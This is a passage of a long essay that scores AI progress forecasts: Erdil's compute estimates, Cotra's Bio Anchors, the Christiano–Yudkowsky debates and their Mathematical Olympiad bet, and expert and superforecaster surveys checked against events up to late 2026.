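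The result depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread. The table starts from 10<sup>28</sup>, the middle of Erdil's range, and shows the chance of success by 2030 before he halves it.

| How the chance of success is spread | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Evenly up to 10<sup>45</sup> | 18% |
| Evenly up to 10<sup>41</sup> | 23% |
| Highest now, falling steadily to zero at 10<sup>45</sup> | 32% |
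| Zero now, rising steadily up to 10<sup>45</sup> | 3% |

Spreading the probability evenly over tenfold increases is a common choice when nobody knows the size of a quantity. But spreading it evenly over the number of operations would put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at about one in 100 trillion. The calculation also treats AI research as a search that succeeds once someone has used enough computing power, although a good idea might shorten the search enormously. The 10% helps show that human-level AI by 2030 isn't absurd, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

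### Moravec's paradox

An estimate for human-level AI as a whole doesn't show which abilities will come first. Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox to predict the order. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had been improving perception and mobility for far longer.

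Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expects AI to struggle with skills that both evolved long ago and mattered a great deal for survival or reproduction, unless it can learn from much more data than a person ever sees. Communication is old but doesn't meet the second condition, because an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is not. People find skills that meet both conditions easy because nearly everyone is good at them. A wide gap between average and excellent people with the same training, as in mathematics, is therefore a sign that AI will learn the skill early.

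Erdil predicted that AI would automate abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, and writing and digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. So far the order looks right, since AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but still struggles with housework. He also expected AI to take over substantial parts of senior management early, but that prediction fits less well with AI's poor record at running businesses.

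This test was fairly easy, however. Erdil published the essay on 27 December 2024, a week after OpenAI announced that o3 had reached grandmaster level in programming contests. Anyone extending the trends of the time would have put software before plumbing.

The theory fits the 2010s less well. Vision is much older than language, yet AI could outline the objects in a photograph as well as people could years before it could hold a good conversation. Erdil could reply that researchers had collected huge numbers of labelled photographs, since his theory allows data to compensate for worse algorithms. But he gives no rule for weighing data against evolutionary age, so the theory can explain almost any order in which abilities appear, once that order is known.

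### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

The best-known forecast based on the brain is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", or Bio Anchors. Cotra asked when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimates how much computing power this would take with 2020 algorithms, and then how soon bigger budgets, cheaper computing and better algorithms would make the training affordable. Epoch AI's summary lists Cotra's six estimates of the computing power needed and the weight Cotra gave each one.

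| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
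| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Feedback here means learning whether a change to the network improved it. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every estimate is too low. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and Cotra chose 2050 as the median.

These inputs depend heavily on judgement. For example, Cotra's estimate for a single brain is 10,000 times Erdil's, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than nature's. But in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander found that the anchors hardly affected the forecast date. Using only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date.

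Bio Anchors' big error was underestimating the speed of progress. It implied that effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that effective computing power must grow by about twelve factors of ten in total, which takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

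Cotra had based the estimate for algorithms mainly on one study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI, and warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this choice. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this. Even if Cotra had used the study's pace, the estimated growth in effective computing power would have been only about 4.7-fold a year.

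Critics are right that brain-based forecasts hide judgement in their inputs, but the harmful judgement in this case was about a trend. Comparing AI with the brain can give a forecaster some idea of how far AI has to go, but the forecaster still has to estimate how fast it is getting there. Erdil's thousandfold growth by 2030 is an estimate of the same kind. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later model that Tom Davidson had built on Bio Anchors, its date for AGI moved to 2030. That doesn't prove the anchors right, because nobody can check how much computing power AGI needs until someone has built it.

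The report could also have expressed more doubt. It gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using single values instead of ranges for uncertain growth rates. Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits on the date in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. 2050 still looks reasonable as a rough upper limit, but such a limit is much less useful for planning than a correct date would have been.

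In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had largely decided Cotra's result. The reader argued that if Cotra had assumed faster progress in algorithms, Cotra might have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only suitable study available at the time, which left little freedom. The reader pointed out that Cotra had shortened the forecast in 2022 through about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. Those changes moved the median to 2040, so reasonable choices of inputs could shift the date by at least a decade, whatever the motive.

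### Erdil's claims in late 2026

Erdil expected AI to gain many abilities within ten years that it completely lacked in March 2025. In the 21 months since, most progress has been on tasks that AI could already do a little. At the start of that period, the best models had time horizons of about an hour. Extrapolating METR's trend predicted the much longer software tasks they do now, although it often underestimated the pace. This supports Erdil's view that extrapolation works for existing abilities, but it is little evidence for or against his claim that it fails for new ones.

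The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. AI was already solving difficult mathematics problems in early 2025, but no benchmark could show how much better it had to become to help prove a conjecture this hard. Trend extrapolation could predict that AI would get better at mathematics, and Moravec's paradox suggested that AI would become good at it early, but neither could predict the date of the proof.

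Erdil gave office work and robotics as examples of areas with no good scale. Office work now has some early measurements, such as Epoch's tests of models on its own staff's work, so forecasters can start to extend a trend there, with the problems of a small and recent series. In robotics they still have little to extend, because scores on chores such as loading a dishwasher are close to zero.

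## What did the bets between Christiano and Yudkowsky settle?

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, debated in a series of long online conversations in the autumn of 2021. Cotra joined in. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about trends, and they discussed what it would mean if AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which it did five years later.

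Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected world output to double over four years (growth of 19% a year) before it ever doubled in one. He gave about a 30% chance to the one-year doubling coming first. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from having little economic effect to overpowering humanity without any such warning.

They also disagreed about how to forecast. Christiano thought trend extrapolation had worked extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth charts mostly find them after the fact. Each thought the present looked much as his own view implied, so they searched for a bet that could show who was right.

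### What makes a trend reliable

Christiano trusts a trend most when many people are working hard to improve the quantity it measures. One clever group can leap far ahead in a small field, but in a large field thousands of people have already tried the obvious ideas, so any new idea adds only a little. He therefore expected single ideas to matter less as AI grew. He said it would surprise him if, within a few years, one clever idea did more good than quadrupling spending on computing power.

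He checked this against the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He first guessed that it would not reach a factor of four. Then he looked up the original paper and found an advantage in computing power of roughly 100 times for English–German translation and 10 times for English–French. He accepted that this counted against his view, but he still expected such gains to become rarer.

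The board game Go was a harder case. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate, made in about five. He first called this five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated it as about ten. He attributed the leap to how few people had worked on Go before. Yudkowsky replied that nobody in the field had announced a year in advance that AI was about to beat the champions. The chart of earlier progress existed by 2014, but to predict the leap, a forecaster would also have needed to know that DeepMind was about to make a much bigger effort than anyone before it.

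Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about what an old forecast had predicted. In 1988 Moravec predicted that a supercomputer costing $10 million would match the computing power of a human brain before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano read it as a forecast for about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of the time.

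Yudkowsky sorted trends by what they measure. A trend in one fixed technology often breaks down. A metric that people can game often keeps following its trend but stops reflecting the ability they care about. Progress across several technologies occasionally jumps when somebody finds a new algorithm as important as the transformer.

Later events give him some support on each point. Reasoning models have set every recent record on Epoch's capabilities index, so the older way of building models no longer drives the trend. OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly on the company's own research tasks than benchmark scores suggest. The index also seems to have grown about twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

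But a faster trend is much less surprising than a jump. At those rates, a forecaster who had extended the old line would have been only about six months behind after a year. Christiano had also said that bigger models might be enough for human-level AI if researchers changed the training objective. Yudkowsky expected that it would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Reasoning models learn from rewards for success as well as from predicting text, which could count as either the change Christiano allowed for or a new insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected.

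### Why the bets were hard to frame

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, robotics and the economic value of language models. Yudkowsky could choose the quantity, and Christiano would predict it by extending its trend. But Yudkowsky would have extended the trend too, which made it hard to find a bet. If a benchmark had risen steadily for two years, he had no particular reason to expect a break in the third. He expected surprises somewhere, but he couldn't have predicted in 2015 that Go would be one of them.

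Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from matching people at a task to surpassing the best of them, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. He expected that somebody would then collect the data, and that Christiano would see these periods getting shorter and predict that they would continue to shorten.

They also considered betting on the number of new ideas. Christiano listed possible changes to the design of language models, and Yudkowsky said which ones he would call large. Christiano pointed out that the field was already making more than one large change a year by that standard. They would have had to bet instead on how much each change improved results, but Yudkowsky doubted that companies would ever publish the comparisons needed for their most expensive models.

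Cotra proposed a bet on several performance metrics. For each metric, researchers would use existing models to work out how performance rises with model size. The bet would be on whether performance rose above the trend on more than a certain number of metrics within two or three years. This suited Yudkowsky's view because he would not have to say which metrics those would be.

A bet on a basket of trends can also distinguish the two views much better than a bet on a single metric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives each of ten trends a 10% chance of breaking upward and Yudkowsky gives each 25%. A break in a given trend is two and a half times as likely on Yudkowsky's view. If the trends are independent, the chance that at least three of the ten break is 7% for Christiano and 47% for Yudkowsky, nearly seven times as high. In practice, one new algorithm could lift several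 metrics at once, so the real difference would be smaller.

Yudkowsky agreed with the idea of betting in principle but doubted that he and Christiano could settle the terms, such as what counts as a break in a trend. He also thought benchmarks were the wrong place to look, because companies optimize for them. He expected people's sense of how intelligent a system is to be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure and bet on.

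Cotra had suggested betting on people's impressions of whether a language model's output makes sense, but nobody worked out the details. Raters could, for example, have compared unlabelled answers from an old model and a new one, with each side predicting how often the raters would prefer the new one. It isn't obvious that human impressions would have been the safer measure. The programmers in METR's trial felt that AI was saving them time, even after hours of use, when it was slowing them down.

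Yudkowsky also named events that would count in Christiano's favour, such as $10 trillion spent on training one model, or salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary good programmers. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn even $10 million. He thought a $10 trillion model would come only after the world had faced the main dangers of AI. Yudkowsky considered these predictions typical of Christiano's view, but Christiano was not prepared to make them.

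### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The one bet with numbers on both sides concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils solve six hard problems over two days. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at twice that. Christiano began below 4%, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the final terms, which cover the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

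| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | 8% | 16% |
| Such an AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No number |
| An AI wins only silver or bronze | About 20%, a rough guess | No number |

Problem 6 would usually count as the hardest. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, because Christiano thought geometry and some algebra would be easier for computers than for people.

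Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where a forecaster gains one bit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log<sub>2</sub>(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain only log<sub>2</sub>(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both thought gold unlikely.

The first serious attempt came in July 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*. They needed up to three days for problems that contestants had to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. They solved problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants managed, as The Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's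 rule problem 3 counted instead. The systems failed problem 3 and the other combinatorics problem.

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. The 2024 system for algebra and number theory had trained on about 80 million statements in the proof language Lean. In 2025, Google used Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

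The wording of the bet could have caused an argument, because Yudkowsky had first spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while the final terms required a gold medal at an Olympiad. Christiano explains the difference in a note that appears in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The result in July 2025 made the difference irrelevant. A comment under Christiano's original post says that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and that he confirmed it.

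Yudkowsky therefore won his bit, although he too had thought the event would probably not happen. A reader who had estimated 30% in the comments did almost a bit better than Yudkowsky. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which he had been more confident about. In 2025 that was problem 6, the only one the winning models missed. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so Christiano can't be scored against him on that prediction.

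### How much one bit is worth

Taken literally, one bit means that someone who trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither had studied closely, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about doubling to a footnote. He added that it would be reasonable to change the weights very little, whoever won. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each forecaster's thinking more than their theories.

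He had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transformation from 30% to perhaps 50%. By Carlsmith's rule, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of an abrupt transformation only from 30% to about 28%.

But Christiano also said that the result would reveal little about extrapolation, because in 2022 there was hardly any trend in automated theorem proving to extrapolate. Few people worked on it and it made little money, and his theory allows sudden progress in such fields. The medal is reasonable evidence against his judgment of what would be difficult for AI, and against the narrow range of outcomes he thought likely. It is much weaker evidence against trusting trends in large, well-funded fields.

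### The Riemann hypothesis before fast growth

Yudkowsky had suggested an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an event that might separate their views. Christiano's account ties AI progress to the economy, with better systems earning more money and attracting more investment. A famous proof earns little, so it has no particular place in that account. In Yudkowsky's view, AI could do astonishing things with little effect on the economy.

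Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof of the conjecture would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, a pace that would double world output in about ten years. He guessed that Yudkowsky might say more than 90%. Yudkowsky's estimate was lower because, although he was confident that growth would stay low, he wasn't sure anyone would get round to proving this particular conjecture before what he called the end of the world. He guessed 65% if the end was fairly distant and 40% if it was within about five years.

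They never agreed on a bet. If they had, the size of Yudkowsky's win would have depended on which of his numbers they used.

| Yudkowsky's probability | Compared with Christiano's one in three | Credit for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Christiano's guess) | 2.7 times as high | 1.4 bits |
| 65% (distant end) | 1.95 times as high | 1.0 bits |
| 40% (end within five years) | 1.2 times as high | 0.3 bits |

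The proof appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code he had produced with Claude. World economic growth was then far below 7%. On 21 November, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement and lists the checks, which included running several independent proof checkers.

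A bettor who wanted to avoid paying could question whether the proof was automated. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he found a simpler setting in which two very different ideas could be combined, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. A person chose the approach, but most people in 2021 would probably have accepted this as a machine proof.

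Mowshowitz also mentions a bet with much simpler terms, which didn't require anyone to decide what counts as sustained growth. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt at even odds that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200.

### Was the proof a jump?

In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that an AI had made progress on a related question about prime numbers, but that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026) that the first result was a colossal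 shock and the second "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

Keating's reaction fits Yudkowsky's picture of the future, in which advances happen suddenly. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still for a proof in about 2035.

Progress was very fast, but weaker results came first, as Christiano would expect. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists an OpenAI model's resolution of a well-known geometry conjecture in May, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (another Millennium Prize problem) in September, and 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October. However, these results gave only six months' warning, and Christiano had expected to see the technology behind transformative AI coming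 years in advance.

Christiano also had good reason to say that the proof didn't count heavily against him, since he had given this outcome a one in three chance. When Yudkowsky asked about that estimate, Christiano replied that a proof was "not that surprising". He did not know how economically useful formal mathematics would be compared with other things AI could do, and he saw an obvious approach to it that already seemed to be working. He also expected 7% growth to come late, which would leave plenty of time for a proof first.

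The other signs on Christiano's list are mixed. He said he would start to believe Yudkowsky if AI looked very smart but added little value, and if the AI industry stayed small. The contrast between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and an AI manager ordering eggs that a café can't cook is close to the first sign. But the industry has clearly not stayed small, given how fast AI companies' revenue has grown. Christiano had forecast that it would soon reach an absurd size, while Yudkowsky's view allowed it to stay small.

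In the reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called the proof the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the same methods should work for anything with a definite test, including building better AI. He had been less sure in 2021. One reason he gave then for not insisting on this bet was that the conjecture might be unusually easy to attack with existing methods, even though those methods were still far from general intelligence.

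His earlier caution fits the evidence so far better. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so it could solve the hardest problems in those fields but struggle to plan a wedding. The forum post *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing worse than people at most office jobs, and that world economic growth could stay below 10% a year during that time. Someone who held that view would have expected a proof without an economic boom and wouldn't need Yudkowsky's theory to explain it.

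The disagreement that started the conversations is still open, because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. A bet on which doubling comes first is awkward because, if Yudkowsky is right, he can't win until almost the end. Christiano tried to fix this by offering to concede early, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that even this was unsatisfying, because by then there might be little time left to collect.

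## Which forecasts of AI progress have been most accurate?

The Olympiad bet compared two people on one question. Larger studies have scored hundreds of people on many questions, and most of those people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The most accurate forecasts for 2026 generally assumed that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. The results for 2025 are more mixed.

### The 2022 tournament

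From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

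| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts beat the superforecasters by about six bits over the four questions, using the same measure as Christiano's bet. If the outcomes were independent, that would be strong evidence for the experts, by a factor of about 65. But progress in the same kind of language model produced all four outcomes, so they are closer to one or two surprises than to four.

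Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how superforecasters could match the experts overall despite doing worse on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but experts were more so. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

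The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend formula. This result favors trend extrapolation, although most of the questions were not about AI. Many questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made it easy for the formulas to be accurate.

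Extrapolating a trend would have been little help with MATH a year earlier. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that they expected the MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13%. It reached 50%, a rise of 2.6 in log-odds instead of the 0.7 they expected. MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. The best published score stayed at about 7% until a new paper appeared one day before the contest's deadline, so extending the published scores would have produced an even worse forecast than the superforecasters'.

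Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the contestants did, and he missed by a large margin. His new forecasts, made in 2022 for July 2023, were more accurate. The results were at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly from its newsletter and X. They were an unusual group, because half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

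| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts. The starting scores include results from o3, which OpenAI announced after the survey had opened. Some early respondents therefore worked from much lower scores, such as 2% on FrontierMath.

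Respondents' median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Their largest miss was on Cybench, where they expected a change of 1.1 in log-odds and the actual change was 2.1. On SWE-bench Verified they overestimated the change, expecting 1.1 when it was 0.5.

A few dozen people explained their forecasts in writing. On Cybench, some whose forecasts were too low had not extended any trend and argued only that the tasks looked hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people whose forecasts were too high said that companies were competing hard on this test, that its tasks suited reasoning models, and that benchmarks usually saturate soon after scores start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the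 score didn't end up closer to 90%.

The explanations people gave for their RE-Bench forecasts come closest to a comparison of methods. People who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the number a naive guess. Those who forecast more than 1.2 tended to argue that companies would optimise for such tasks, and a few forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest that the tasks allow. The actual score fell between 0.9 and 1.2, and people who forecast in that range relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement. This is only weak evidence for trend extrapolation, because few people wrote explanations and those who extended a trend often got different numbers.

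Extending a trend did not make the revenue forecasts accurate. The respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, however, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, a tripling, would have given only $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold.

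The median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Cotra ranked third of the 421, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts had still been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra had predicted revenue of $17 billion.

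### The expert panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts since the summer of 2025. At the end of that year, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

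A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so AI as a whole had advanced less than the individual scores suggest. The forecast was still too low, since 14% a year later amounts to only about two of the 15 problems.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

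The experts' answers about later years are harder to defend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's long-run average. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert told the Forecasting Research Institute that it would reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue until December and then slow to less than a quarter of its pace. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their answers are also consistent with trend damping.

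The superforecasters gave the earlier date this time, although in 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts. The tournament therefore doesn't show that experts always forecast AI better.

### The dispute over the panel's three scenarios

One of the panel's best-known results can't be scored in the usual way. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match. But it reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

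In November 2025 the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* raised two objections. The first was that even the survey's slow scenario described a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots able to load a dishwasher in some homes. Because there was no option for a near standstill, respondents might treat the slow scenario as the minimum and raise their other expectations. One of the panel report's co-authors replied that choosing the slow scenario as "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

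The second objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning. A blogger called titotal raised the same objection, and by 2 December the institute had changed its wording. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

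The second objection is clearly right. The first is plausible, but nobody can tell how much the scenarios influenced the answers without asking similar people a different version of the question. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems. By late 2026 that was already too slow for mathematics, but the scenario may have been too fast for robotics, since the simulated robots tested in November still failed at tasks involving dishwashers.

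### Todd's forecasts

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 compared his own forecasts with events so far.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Latest result in his review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
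| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

The first two forecasts were much too low, although Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel. The revenue forecast may turn out too high. Superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, who had at least seven more months of information, predicted a lower score for a date a year later. The log-odds of the score rose by 0.78 during 2025, and the same pace would have given about 55% by September 2026, which was better than Todd's forecast but still too low. Cotra's January forecast of about 80% by December, based on Epoch's capabilities index, was much closer. One slow year on FrontierMath had little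 effect on the index.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He thinks a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That is a loose test, because 18 months is three times the promised period and he doesn't list the promises.

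### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

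What the researchers had forecast happened less than two years after they answered, about 28 years earlier than they predicted. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at AI conferences.

The survey's other dates are difficult to reconcile with this one. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, twelve years before the famous problem. Strictly speaking, that isn't a contradiction, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at problems that have defeated them all. But it would be odd for such machines to need another twelve years. (The date for automating all occupations was 2098, so the answers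 still depended heavily on the wording.)

Other groups did better, though not well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, only about 5% of it falls before the end of 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

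In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts. Under the question's strict terms, the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof, so a forecaster who expected a proof in 2026 could reasonably have given a later date.

### The pace of AI 2027

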